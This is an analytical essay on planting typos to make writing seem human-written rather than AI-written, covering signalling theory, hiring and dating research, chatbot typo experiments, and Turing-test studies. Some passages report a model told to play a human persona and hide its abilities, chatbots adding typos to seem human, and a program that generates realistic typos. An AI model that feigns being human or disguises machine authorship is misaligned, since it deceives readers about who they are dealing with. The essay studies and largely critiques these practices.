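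These practices affect the writing differently. A writer who gives up the em dash loses a useful punctuation mark, and one who searches for a good quotation spends time but may end up with a better post. Planted errors make the text worse by the writer's own standards, which is supposedly why they persuade readers. Writers who use a model also do these things. Marcy and Chou both say they use one, and their edits make its contribution harder to see.

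### The best case for a planted typo

Zhu and Molnar's formula gives a rough idea of when a typo could help the sender. In the same invented example, readers give a score of 6 to a sender known to have written the message and 4 to one known to have used a model. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the sender used a model gives a 5.4. If a typo cuts that chance to 10%, the score rises to 5.8, so the typo helps as long as the reader deducts less than 0.4 points for carelessness.

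A reader who doesn't suspect machine writing already gives the sender a score of 6, and a typo can only lower it. So a planted error makes most sense where readers are suspicious and minor slips do little harm. A cover letter to a sceptical recruiter may be such a case, while an apology to a friend almost certainly isn't. This assumes that a typo lowers suspicion, which depends on what readers believe and on who else is planting typos.

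In *UK Employers Seek Typos to Spot AI-Written Applications*, a survey of 250 British business leaders by the consulting firm BCG, 69% preferred applications with minor spelling or grammar mistakes because the mistakes reassured them that the applicant had not used AI. In the same survey, 75% said that applicants' use of AI had made it harder and slower to find the best people. An applicant who believed these figures would be sensible to leave a mistake in. But the leaders were describing a general preference, and they might choose differently between two real applications, one clean and one with a misspelling in the first line.

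In research published in 2006, Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, found that spelling mistakes in dating profiles put people off. Readers took them as a sign that the writer was uneducated or did not care. Hindi (2026), in *Does a typo prove you're human?*, reports Ellison's view that the meaning of a typo has now "come full circle", so that it may show that the writer cares, "because you took the time to write it yourself".

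When only careful people produced clean text, an error suggested that the writer had skipped a step. Anyone can now get clean text from a model in seconds, so an error may suggest that the writer did the work by hand. Technology has changed how people see errors before. Waters describes how readers in sixteenth-century England treated misprints as an unavoidable result of printing, and how authors issued lists of corrections that blamed absent or drunken printers. Typewriters changed that by making the writer responsible for mistakes, and language models could plausibly make typos seem less like a personal failing again.

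Ellison said "maybe", though, and was describing a shift still under way, with "no established norms" yet about using AI to write. A typo that charms one recipient may seem careless to another, and the writer seldom knows how someone will react.

### Worse prose for poor judges

Andy Hollandbeck, an editor at the Saturday Evening Post, finds the idea of adding errors on purpose humiliating. In *Contrariwise* (2026), Hollandbeck describes it as "lowering your standards to prove that you have some" and as a surrender to the technology, because it concedes that the machine's work is better. Hollandbeck also objects that anyone can tell a model to misspell one word in 2,000, and that fraudsters, who have long put small mistakes in their emails to seem genuine, would welcome a public that trusts typos.

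A related complaint applies to writers who never plant an error. In *How the AI Writing Panic Is Making Us All Worse Writers*, Alberto argues that people who avoid every mark of machine prose still "bend their writing to the will of the machine", since they choose what to avoid based on its habits. Alberto jokes that they would name only two values of the French Revolution to avoid writing a list of three.

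The readers these writers are trying to satisfy are also poor judges of whether text is machine-written, and often confident ones. In the BCG survey, 66% of the business leaders thought it easy to tell when an applicant had used AI, which is hard to reconcile with experimental results. One of Dibia's reviewers suspected that a book was AI-written partly because of its em dashes, and Johnson told Chen about briefly wondering the same about the Bible after finding em dashes in it. A writer who changes a text to satisfy such readers makes an unnecessary correction and may reinforce their belief in a bad rule.

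The objection is weaker for people with little power. An editor at an established magazine can insist on error-free copy without much risk. A job applicant can't do much about a recruiter who distrusts error-free writing, and may reasonably accept one typo to get an interview.

However, a deliberate typo is riskier for some applicants than for others. Ellison's older finding that people read errors as a lack of education presumably still applies to writers whose education or English a reader already doubts. A slip by a native speaker with a good degree can pass as a sign of human writing. An applicant with a foreign name may seem unable to write English if they make the same slip, or seem to have used a machine if their prose is perfect. If planted errors became normal, clean writing would look even more suspicious, and second-language writers who have worked hard to remove their mistakes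 would be among the most harmed.

### How common the practice is

Nobody seems to have surveyed writers on whether they plant errors, so the evidence that they do is anecdotal. It looks stronger than it is because there are many articles, but these often draw on one another. Ellison's remark about typos appeared in Time in February 2026 and again in The Atlantic in May, and the University of Michigan reported both. Vermes's *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They’re Not AI* then summarised the Atlantic article for the website Futurism. The people named in these reports are mostly copywriters, bloggers and entrepreneurs, who write in public for a living or for their business and have unusual reasons to worry about being taken for AI.

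The closest survey, *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?*, suggests the opposite. In June 2026, Omni Calculator asked 921 American workers how AI had changed their messages, and two in five said they had dropped small typos and imperfections since they began using it. At least in this group, AI has probably removed more errors than people have added for fear of being mistaken for it.

When asked to choose between a slightly messy message obviously written by a colleague and a flawless one written by a machine, 51% of the same workers preferred the messy one and 25% the flawless one. The question told them who had written each message, so their answers show a preference for human writing more than for mistakes. They were divided about colleagues who used AI, as 30% thought that such a colleague "didn't care enough" to write the message and 32% thought the colleague efficient and smart.

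One experiment suggests that a warning alone does not make people disguise their writing. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, researchers warned some writers about a scan for AI. These writers were indistinguishable from the others on every measured feature of behaviour and style, and both groups took nearly all their wording from the chatbot. However, the writers had little to lose if a scan caught them, unlike a student who could fail a course, and a warning about a scan may not make people think of a reader who looks for typos.

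## When an error can work as a sign of a human writer

A planted typo makes its writer look a little careless. Writers who use one hope readers will take it as a sign of human authorship, since nobody seems likely to choose to look careless. Signalling theory, which began in economics and biology in the 1970s, explains when this hope is justified. A signal is something a writer does to convince readers of a fact about the writer that they cannot check directly, in this case that the writer wrote the text without a model. A drawback such as looking careless makes a signal believable only if it is greater for people who are lying, and the drawback of a typo is almost the same for them as for honest writers.

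### Why the cost has to differ

The economist Michael Spence (1973) made the argument about education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, an employer cannot tell when hiring which workers will produce 1 and which will produce 2. Education doesn't change anyone's output, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1, counting time and strain as well as money, and the more productive workers half as much.

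Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* would earn any worker 1 more. It would cost a less productive worker y*, so they will not do it if y* is above 1. It would cost a more productive worker only y*/2, so they will do it if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly. The employer sees each worker's output after hiring and has no reason to change the rule. If education cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

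Biologists have a similar argument about animals. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) argued that a peacock's long tail makes it easier for predators to see and catch, so only the best males can bear one. A peahen who prefers long tails gets a male that has passed a test, and a weak male cannot fake this. Zahavi called such a burden a handicap. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) showed mathematically that a handicap can work as a signal only if it is a heavier burden for worse males.

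Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's idea that waste makes a signal honest, and argue that Grafen's model never supported it. They cite later theoretical work in which costs to honest signallers are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. A signal can be honest even if it costs truthful senders nothing, as long as lying would be costly. It can also stay honest if truthful senders gain more from being believed than liars do.

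An embarrassing typo helps an honest writer only if the same typo would hurt a dishonest writer more. The popular argument for planting typos leaves out this condition. It is based on the assumption that anything embarrassing must be sincere, and in this it resembles Zahavi's version of the handicap principle.

### Signals that are hard to fake

In *Signals in Social Supernets*, Judith Donath (2007) of the MIT Media Lab applies signalling theory to profiles on social networking sites and distinguishes assessment signals from conventional ones. An assessment signal is reliable because producing it requires the quality it indicates, as lifting a 500-pound weight requires strength. A conventional signal, such as the age someone types into an online profile, has its meaning only by custom. Laws and social pressure discourage people from faking conventional signals. For example, anyone can buy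 a siren and speed through traffic, but people who do so without being emergency responders risk punishment.

A typo is a conventional signal, because dishonest writers can make one too. No law or custom punishes people who plant one. Donath adds that a costly signal is reliable only about the resource it uses up. An expensive car shows that its owner is rich, but not that the owner is attractive. By the same reasoning, an embarrassing typo shows at most that the writer can put up with embarrassment.

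Zhu and Molnar list three qualities, taken from earlier research, that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, other people can verify it, and the sender gives something up. A typo has only the third quality.

Readers may trust a typo because of what communication researchers call warranting. Walther and Parks proposed in 2002 that people trust information about someone to the extent that they think the person could not have manipulated it. A newspaper photographer's picture of someone, for example, should persuade them more than one the person supplied. *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues, 2009) tested the idea with mock Facebook profiles. When 125 participants judged how attractive a profile's owner was, friends' comments influenced them more than the owner's own statements.

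An earlier experiment with 115 students, on how outgoing the owner seemed, gave less clear results. They fitted warranting but also the rival idea that unflattering information carries extra weight because people normally present themselves well.

Both ideas help explain why a typo might convince someone, since it is unflattering and looks accidental. But warranting depends on what the reader thinks the writer could have arranged, so a reader who has never heard of planted errors will trust a typo that the writer deliberately added in two seconds.

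### A small model of the planted error

A simple model shows what would have to be true for a planted error to work. Let B be what a writer gains when a reader believes that a person wrote the text. Let h be what an error costs an honest writer, and m what it costs an impostor, meaning someone who passes off machine-written text as their own. An honest writer will include an error if h is below B. An impostor will leave it out if m is above B. So the error separates the two only if

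h < B < m

In Spence's example, B is the pay difference of 1, h is y*/2 and m is y*.

For a typo, m is close to h, because both consist mostly of the reader's lower opinion of someone who misspells words, and the reader sees the same page in either case. The only difference is effort. An honest writer can just leave a mistake in, while an impostor usually starts with clean text and has to ask the model for a mistake or change a letter by hand. An opinion piece on the website The Good Men Project points out that a model will also produce awkward pauses and chaotic phrasing on request.

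Suppose, with invented figures, that B is 10, the penalty for looking careless is 3 for anyone, and the impostor's extra trouble adds 0.5. Then h is 3 and m is 3.5, so both writers include the error and readers learn nothing from it. The error would distinguish them only if B were between 3 and 3.5. If B were below 3, neither would plant an error, and any mistakes would be accidental.

An error can also be worse for honest writers than for impostors. A copywriter who takes pride in clean prose might put h at 5, as might someone writing in a second language if readers judge their slips more harshly. When B is between 3.5 and 5, these honest writers would send clean text while impostors planted errors, so an error would be a sign of a machine.

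Errors could in principle still work as a sign of a human writer if human writers gain more from being believed than senders who use a model, as Penn and Számadó's point about truthful senders suggests. Someone who apologises to a friend probably cares more about being believed than a company that sends a thousand marketing emails. But the company has to ask the model for mistakes only once, so they take very little effort per email. In a misconduct case, students who used a model and students who didn't gain equally from being believed, because their degrees are at stake either way.

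### What happened to the cover letter

Cover letters were once a useful signal because good ones took able applicants less effort to write than others, but much of that difference has disappeared. On the website Freelancer.com, workers bid for jobs with written proposals, and tailoring one to the job used to take time and skill. Galdin and Silbert (2025) conclude in *Making Talk Cheap* that these proposals worked as signals of ability in Spence's sense until language models disrupted them.

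Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications on the same site, which in April 2023 gave workers on some membership plans a tool that drafts a tailored letter in one click. Employers could not see who used it. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, which narrowed the gap between good and poor applicants. After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and the chance that the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%.

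The correlation fell both for letters written with the tool and for letters written without it. Employers could not tell the two apart, so people who still wrote their own letters presumably got less credit for it. The tool may not be the only cause, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and some workers could have used that instead.

Honest writers might want to promise not to use a model, but readers have no reason to believe them. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models this problem as a game in which a professor writes recommendation letters for strong and typical students. When AI cuts the cost of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1, the employer considers letters one time in six, down from two in three. The employer hires fewer students, and the professor ends up worse off than without AI. The paper attributes this loss to the professor's inability to commit to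 not using it.

Typos have never been much harder for impostors to produce than for genuine writers, as tailored letters once were, so planting typos should stop working sooner, once enough impostors do it.

### Accidental errors and planted ones

An error can be good evidence of a human writer even if nobody planted it. Grafen gives the example of the angler fish, which attracts prey with a lure that looks like a worm. Worms do not wriggle to inform fish, and would be better off if fish did not notice. But a fish that chases wriggling things usually finds a worm, so the habit benefits it, and the angler fish exploits that habit.

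An accidental typo is not meant to convince anyone, and it is evidence of a human writer because people make such slips more often than models do. A planted typo imitates these slips, and it works only while most errors are accidental. Grafen describes cheats as imposing "a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal".

Errors can become much weaker evidence of a human writer when impostors plant them. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all texts are machine-written, and that errors appear by accident in 30% of human texts and 5% of machine texts. Out of 100 texts of each kind, 30 human texts and 5 machine texts contain an error, so a text with an error is human 30 times out of 35, or 86% of the time. If impostors plant enough errors to raise the machine figure to 25%, a text with an error is human only 30 times out of 55, or 55% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of a human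 author drops from 6 to 1.2.

The table also shows what happens when honest writers plant errors. "Clean" means that the text would otherwise contain no error.

| Who plants errors | Human texts with an error | Machine texts with an error | Chance that a text with an error is human | Chance that a clean text is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Half of honest writers with clean text | 65% | 5% | 93% | 27% |
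| About a fifth of impostors with clean text | 30% | 25% | 55% | 48% |
| Half of each group | 65% | 53% | 55% | 42% |

The second row shows the outcome that people who recommend planted errors must be hoping for. Errors become even stronger evidence of a human author, but honest writers who proofread come under more suspicion, because the chance that a clean text is human drops from 42% to 27%. It would take few impostors to produce the third row. If slightly more than a quarter of those with clean machine-written text planted an error, errors would be equally common in human and machine text and would give no information. If more of them did so, an error would suggest a machine.

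In the last row, both groups plant errors equally often. A clean text is as suspicious as it was at the start, but an error has lost most of its value as a sign of a human writer. An honest writer who plants one raises the chance from 42% to 55%, while the first honest writer to try it would have raised it to 86%.

All these figures assume that half of the texts are machine-written. If 80% are, a text with an error has a 60% chance of being human-written when nobody plants errors, and a 23% chance when impostors have planted enough that 25% of machine-written texts contain one.

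Readers are unlikely to keep up with such changes because they seldom find out who wrote the emails or cover letters they read, and Milička's participants did not improve without feedback. In contrast, employers in Spence's model correct their beliefs because they see each worker's output after hiring, and a fish finds out immediately whether it has caught a worm.

A typo could keep persuading readers long after it had stopped being good evidence of a human writer. Conversely, a reader who has seen several articles about planted typos may dismiss all errors as evidence, even though most are probably still accidental.

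### Who can afford a typo

How much an error counts against a writer also depends on what the reader already knows about the writer. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, studied countersignalling, in which people of high quality leave out a signal that people of middling quality feel they must send. In one of their examples, people of average education write neatly, while the well educated often scribble illegibly.

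They illustrate the theory with a job interview. Candidates are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer, and those worth 400 are as common as those worth 900. The middle and top candidates had good grades at school. The employer will also hear from each candidate's former boss, who praises the top candidates, criticises the lowest and is equally likely to praise or criticise the middle ones. Suppose the employer believes that only middle candidates mention their grades.

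The employer values a middling candidate who mentions grades at 700. A middling candidate who stays silent looks like a top candidate half the time and a low one the other half, for an average of 650, so mentioning grades is better. A top candidate can count on the boss's praise, so silence gives 900 and mentioning grades only 700. The employer's belief is therefore correct.

Clean prose, like good grades, is a sign of competence, and a writer already known to be competent can do without it. An established author can send an editor a note with a typo because the editor has read the author's books and will not suspect incompetence. A job applicant unknown to the recruiter is like a middling candidate who needs to show good grades, and does better to proofread.

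The advantage depends on a reliable reputation. If the boss's reports are misleading a quarter of the time for the top and bottom candidates, staying silent is worth 712.5 to a top candidate, barely more than the 700 for speaking up. At 30%, the same arithmetic gives 690, so top candidates should mention their grades. Writers should therefore expect to benefit from looking careless only if they are sure that the reader knows their quality.

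Feltovich and colleagues also tested whether people behave this way. In 1995 they had participants play two versions of a signalling game, which differed only in whether the receiver had extra information about the sender. Play was almost the same in both versions at first. Later, many high-quality senders stopped signalling in the version with extra information, but almost none did in the other.

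Countersignalling explains why a famous person's typo can seem charming, but such a typo is evidence of status and only weak evidence of who wrote the text. An established author could leave a typo in a model's text as safely as in their own. A good reputation lowers both h and m, so it does not help a reader tell the honest writer from the impostor.

### Signals with a better cost structure

Authorship depends on how a text was produced, and a model can produce the same words as a person. Mezeklieva (2026) makes a related point in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, using the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between what a system can do and the history that gives its output meaning. Better signals than a typo give evidence of that history, and are easy to produce for someone who did the writing but hard for anyone else.

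A declaration with a penalty for lying is the closest equivalent to Donath's siren. An honest writer can easily write "I did not use AI", while a writer who lies is punished if someone finds out. The weakness is enforcement, because a small chance of getting caught has to be offset by a large penalty. If the chance is 2%, the penalty has to be more than 50 times what an impostor gains from being believed to deter the lie.

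A writer's declaration of human authorship proves nothing about the text, so catching liars depends entirely on other evidence. Punishing writers on suspicion would not solve this problem. If an ordinary reader flags 59% of machine texts and 41% of human ones, the punishment would fall on honest writers about 70% as often as on impostors.

Checkable personal detail is harder to fake than a declaration. Donath describes Sconex, a social networking site for high school students, which asked people who wanted to join a school's group questions that only real students could easily answer, such as what colour the lockers on the third floor were. Mentioning what the recipient said at lunch last week works the same way in a letter, if the recipient remembers it.

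Details that nobody can check are much weaker signs of a human writer. Donath notes that people can copy references to obscure books from someone else's profile, and Jakesch's participants wrongly took mentions of family as signs of a human writer. Even a detail that the reader can confirm shows only that someone who knew it was involved, because that person could have given it to a model that wrote the letter.

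Drafts and edit history are more direct evidence of authorship because they record how the text was written. A person who writes in a word processor that saves old versions gets this evidence without extra work. Someone passing off machine-written text as their own would have to create a believable series of false starts and revisions, which takes far longer than adding a typo.

A record of typing does not prove that the typist thought of the words, because people can retype a machine's answer. Honest writers may also have nothing to show, because they wrote on paper, composed the piece in their heads or deleted their drafts. Others may not want a teacher or an employer to read their abandoned sentences.

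A live conversation about the text tests what the writer knows. Someone who spent a week on an essay can usually explain why a paragraph is there and what they left out. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models a similar choice for job applicants, who can show their ability through a written application or through "hard" evidence such as a supervised work trial. In the model, AI helps weaker applicants more than stronger ones with the writing and helps no one with the trial. Strong applicants who want to stand out with the least effort therefore use the trial first, and add more polished writing only if the trial is too short to deter weaker applicants from imitating them.

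Employers have limited time for trials. In Vaccari's model, when an outside rule raises the minimum amount of testing, the company that sells AI assistance may switch from serving strong applicants to weak ones, and employers can end up learning less.

A conversation about a text can show whether someone understands it, but not whether they wrote it. An impostor can study a machine-written essay and defend it well, while an honest student may do badly because they are nervous or speaking a second language. If the conversation is typed, the person can pass the questions to a model.

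Reputation works differently, by discouraging lying among people who have something to lose. Spence assumes that most job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and that signalling costs take its place. Writers who publish regularly can build such a reputation, and readers can compare each new piece with their earlier ones.

An editor or teacher who has watched a writer work can also vouch for them, and risks their own credibility by doing so. Donath similarly argues that links to real acquaintances make a profile more believable, since those people have in effect checked it, but that someone who links to everybody stops being useful as a reference.

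Reputation is evidence about past work and does not prove that the writer produced this text alone. An author with twenty honest books could have started using a model last month, at little risk if readers cannot detect it. Newcomers have no reputation to rely on, so a typo can hurt them most. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and the chance of hearing from an employer rose by 22% after the letter-writing tool appeared on Freelancer.com. They warn that this may favour established workers over people trying to enter the market.

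## What experiments show about errors and perceived authorship

An error helps a writer if it persuades readers that a person wrote the text and does the writer less harm in other ways than it does good. Researchers have tested both effects, but usually separately and mostly with chat messages. Very few experiments have tested whether a typo in a finished letter or essay makes readers more likely to think a person wrote it.

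### Chatbots that make typos

Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, had people put prepared questions to a "chatbot" that a researcher was actually running. Some participants received replies with typos and others did not. Those who saw typos thought the respondent seemed less human, less intelligent and less socially attractive.

Bührke, Brendel and colleagues, in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, found much the same with four German-language chatbots for a bicycle rental service. Two were human-like, with a name, emoticons and pauses that imitated typing, and two were plain. One of each kind made typos such as "erntal" for "rental", based on a classification of real typists' errors. Each of 228 participants made a booking with one of the four. Typos lowered the human-like chatbot's average humanness score from 6.50 to 5.76. The plain chatbot's score fell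 from 4.33 to 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants blamed the developer and called the typos "a sign of unprofessionalism".

This result is only limited evidence against typos as a sign of human authorship. The human-like chatbot introduced itself as Laura but said it was not a human being, so a typo could hardly have persuaded anyone that a person was typing. Two of the several questions that made up the humanness score were about whether the chatbot seemed competent and conscientious, so typos may have lowered the score just by making it look careless.

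Some of the same researchers later proposed that seeming human changes how people judge errors, the reverse of errors making an author seem human. According to Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, people expect humans to make small errors, so the more human a chatbot seems, the more normal its errors seem and the less users look for someone to blame. Two experiments generally supported this. If this is right, people forgive a typo more easily when its author seems human.

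### Errors that the sender corrects

Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, found that a chat agent seems more human when it makes a typo and then corrects it. In their experiments with customer service and research chats, the agent corrected the typo in its next message, for example by writing "helo" and then "*help". Participants rated the agent's humanness on a seven-point scale.

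| What participants saw | No typo | Typo left in | Typo corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat with a scripted chatbot (385 people) | 3.27 | – | 3.99 |
| Live chat with a research assistant (200) | 3.58 | – | 4.31 |
| Screenshot of a greeting (301) | 2.73 | – | 5.15 |
| Live chat with a scripted chatbot (518) | 3.45 | 3.50 | 4.07 |
| Greeting shown line by line, agent's identity not stated (130) | 3.14 | – | 4.97 |
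| The same, agent described as a person (129) | 3.78 | – | 5.30 |
| The same, agent described as a chatbot (127) | 2.53 | – | 3.25 |

The corrected typo raised the agent's perceived humanness every time. In a further experiment with 815 people, it raised it more than a name, a gender or a photograph of a person did. Bluvstein and colleagues think a correction suggests a mind that is following the conversation and cares how it comes across, which people do not expect of machines.

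An uncorrected typo had no measurable effect. The scores of 3.50 and 3.45 come from about 350 people, enough to rule out a gain of much more than 0.4 points. This may be partly because people overlook typos. When asked afterwards which typo the agent had made, 38% of the participants who had seen uncorrected typos answered wrongly, compared with 15% of those who had seen corrected ones. But the results were the same when the researchers excluded the participants who answered wrongly, so the correction must do more than draw attention to the typo.

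The gain depended heavily on what other evidence participants had. A corrected typo added 2.42 points when they saw only a greeting, but between 0.62 and 0.73 points when they held a real conversation, where the scripted chatbot's canned replies were presumably evidence too. The researchers excluded 51 of the 603 people recruited for the second chatbot experiment because their questions had exposed how the program worked, and a typo probably would not have changed those people's minds.

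The scale measures more than beliefs about authorship. Participants who had been told that the agent was a chatbot still rated it 0.72 points more human when it corrected a typo, though all of them recalled afterwards that it was a chatbot. The scale's questions included whether the agent would get a joke and whether it ever got tired. An agent can score higher on such questions because it seems warmer, even if people's beliefs about what it is stay the same.

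Popular accounts tend to overlook the importance of correcting the error. The Atlantic mentions that chatbots make a better impression when they make and correct errors, but then concludes that a spelling mistake is "a kind of anthropomorphizing event". Bluvstein and colleagues tested uncorrected typos separately in two experiments, and the typos did not make the agent seem more human in either.

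### Errors in finished text

A reader of a letter or an essay sees only the final version, so any typo is either gone or uncorrected. The closest equivalents of "*help" are a crossed-out word on paper or a second email correcting the day of a meeting. So the best evidence that errors make people seem human comes from exchanges in which the reader sees both the error and its correction, and most writers who plant typos are not in that situation.

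The wider literature on telling human from machine text offers little help. *What Distinguishes AI-Generated from Human Writing?* (Georgiou, 2026) reviews 40 journal articles and sorts the cues they studied into five families. The largest covers surface features such as vocabulary, grammatical patterns, readability and punctuation. Georgiou's summary table does not include spelling mistakes, and the main conclusion is that no cue works everywhere. A cue that separates human from machine abstracts in one discipline can weaken in another genre, and editing or paraphrasing weakens most cues.

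Two other studies offer only indirect evidence because neither manipulated errors. Jakesch and colleagues compared existing profiles and found that readers were slightly more suspicious of those with grammatical problems. In Tabach (2026), judges slightly favoured documents by writers who had been warned about an AI scan, but only 21 people wrote the documents, so a few unusual writers could have produced the difference.

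The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers would add the same kinds of errors to a random half of the human texts and a random half of the machine texts, then ask readers who wrote each one. This would separate the effect of the errors on readers' answers from the effect of other features that tend to accompany errors in real writing.

If human and machine texts contain the same errors, the errors carry no information about who wrote a text. Readers who call more texts human because of them have changed their bias but are no better at telling the two apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers flag 59% of machine texts and 41% of human ones as machine-written when the texts are clean. With typos in every text, they might flag 49% and 32%. Their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.45 in both cases. Nine fewer honest writers in every 100 would be wrongly suspected, and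 ten more machine texts in every 100 would pass as human.

### What errors cost the writer

The drawbacks of errors are better documented. Ellison found, in interviews with 34 users of one dating site, that misspellings in profiles put people off. Interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how many dates someone loses because of a misspelling. Ellison's more recent view that a typo may now show care is an informed opinion about changing norms, and nobody seems to have repeated the research since language models became common. According to Hindi, Ellison assumes that people will eventually develop shared expectations about writing with AI.

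Experiments on other kinds of text support the old finding. Bluvstein and colleagues cite several from before ChatGPT in which people who read emails or essays with spelling and grammar mistakes judged the writers less competent, less trustworthy or less intelligent. The mistakes appeared in finished texts, with no sign that the writers had noticed them.

Readers also attach different meanings to different misspellings. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025), participants compared pairs of tweets that were identical except for the spelling of one word, such as "nvr" and "never", so any difference in the ratings must have come from the spelling. They rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, both from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. Earlier research that Nguyen and Rosseel review links unconventional spellings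 with youth, informality, nonconformity and lower perceived intelligence. A writer who adds "nvr" to seem human may therefore also seem young.

Nguyen and Rosseel gave the same task to language models, and the models' ratings generally correlated strongly with people's. A model that screens job applications may well judge a careless writer much as people do. The models had also, in effect, learned which spellings people associate with a casual young writer, which would help anyone who wanted a machine to imitate one.

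The most concrete estimate of the penalty for errors comes from hiring. In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens and colleagues (2023) had 445 recruiters judge fictitious CVs. CVs with many spelling errors were 18.5 percentage points less likely to lead to an interview than error-free ones, and CVs with a few were 7.3 points less likely. The recruiters' impressions of the applicants explained about half of the penalty. Lower perceived mental ability accounted for 32.2% of the penalty, lower perceived conscientiousness for 12.1% and weaker perceived interpersonal skills for 9.0%.

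These figures seem to conflict with the BCG survey, in which most of the British business leaders preferred applications with minor mistakes. The survey is newer, and recruiters may have changed their minds since machine-written applications became common. However, only the recruiters were judging particular applicants. Settling whether the penalty for errors still applies would require a new version of the CV experiment, with recruiters who suspect that some applicants used a model.

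### Machines that make mistakes

The idea that a machine could pass as human by making mistakes is as old as the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems, since it would be too accurate. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In a sample dialogue, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621 instead of 105,721.

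Turing's paper does not recommend typographical errors, though writers sometimes credit him with the idea. He had the players type their answers so that their voices would not give them away, and the mistakes he discussed were in arithmetic. A deliberately wrong sum hides something the machine does better than people, while a typo imitates a physical limitation, since human fingers sometimes hit the wrong key. Bluvstein and colleagues suspect that this is why slips between neighbouring keys seem so human, though they did not compare them with other kinds of typo.

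Typing errors entered these experiments with the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist won the first contest in 1991, when five of the ten judges took it for a person. The Economist credited this partly to the program's imitation of human typing errors, though that is a reporter's explanation. The program also had an advantage in its subject. Each entrant chose one, and Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", in which a nonsensical reply can pass for a joke.

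Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much larger version of the game with modern language models. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then decided which was the person. Interrogators would pick a model indistinguishable from people half the time, but they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* attributes this to the model pretending to be less capable than it was. The researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

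Without the persona, the same model won only 36% of its games. But the persona included short, casual replies and a lack of enthusiasm, so the comparison can't show how much any misspellings contributed. The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, quoted in The Decoder, called the result "a bit ironic" because the model had to hide its ability to produce pages of well-organised text in seconds. Segerie also concluded that the bar for seeming human had probably been lower than most people expected.

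The effect also appears when people only read conversations with the machine. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave transcripts of an earlier round of such conversations to people who had not taken part. These readers judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual people. Like someone reading a forwarded email exchange, they could not ask questions of their own.

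A simple program can make realistic typos without a language model. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a short program called MulTypo to test how well models handle misspelled questions. It picks words at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so it chooses a nine-letter word 1.5 times as often as a four-letter one. It then picks a position, usually towards the middle or end of the word, where people tend to make mistakes. There it replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, inserts one, drops one or swaps two. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, because most such mistakes happen that way.

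The researchers showed people 30 misspelled sentences in their own language, half altered by MulTypo and half by a cruder program that did not account for keyboard layout. On average, English speakers thought the typos looked natural in 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 of the cruder program's. MulTypo did significantly better in all of the 12 languages tested except Arabic.

The evaluation lacked an important comparison with sentences that people had actually mistyped. Real typing errors might have looked natural in 14 sentences out of 15, or in only 10. Many of the sentences also had errors in 40% or 70% of their words, far more than a letter or an essay would contain. Two or three errors on a page should be easier to make convincing. At a minimum, the results show that a few simple rules about keyboards produce errors that people usually accept as natural, so an impostor's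 extra trouble in the previous section's model is close to zero.

### Whether the gain covers the cost

Nobody has measured both effects on the same readers, but the CV experiment allows a rough calculation. Suppose that a few errors lower an applicant's chance of an interview by 7.3 percentage points, and that they also reduce the chance that the recruiter suspects a machine from 30% to 10%, as in the earlier invented example. Let P be the amount, in percentage points, by which suspicion lowers the chance of an interview. The errors help the applicant only if

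0.20 × P > 7.3

so P has to be above 36.5 points. That is about twice the penalty for a CV full of spelling errors. If the errors removed 50 points of suspicion instead of 20, P would still have to be above 14.6. Some recruiters may reject suspected machine text that firmly, but an applicant would need to know that the recruiter was one of them. The calculation also takes for granted that the errors reduce suspicion, which no experiment on finished text has shown.

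The tradeoff is different for a student who fears a misconduct charge. A typo might lose the student one mark out of 100, while a finding of misconduct could lose them the whole grade or more. If the typo lowered the chance of such a finding by just two percentage points, it would be worth making. This is probably why planting errors appeals to students more than the evidence on readers' reactions would justify. But a teacher who already believes the student cheated may see the typo as a clumsy disguise, which would make matters worse.

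In the CV experiment, recruiters' doubts about applicants' mental ability accounted for the largest measured part of the penalty for errors, which may explain why a typo is riskiest for applicants whose education or English a recruiter already doubts.

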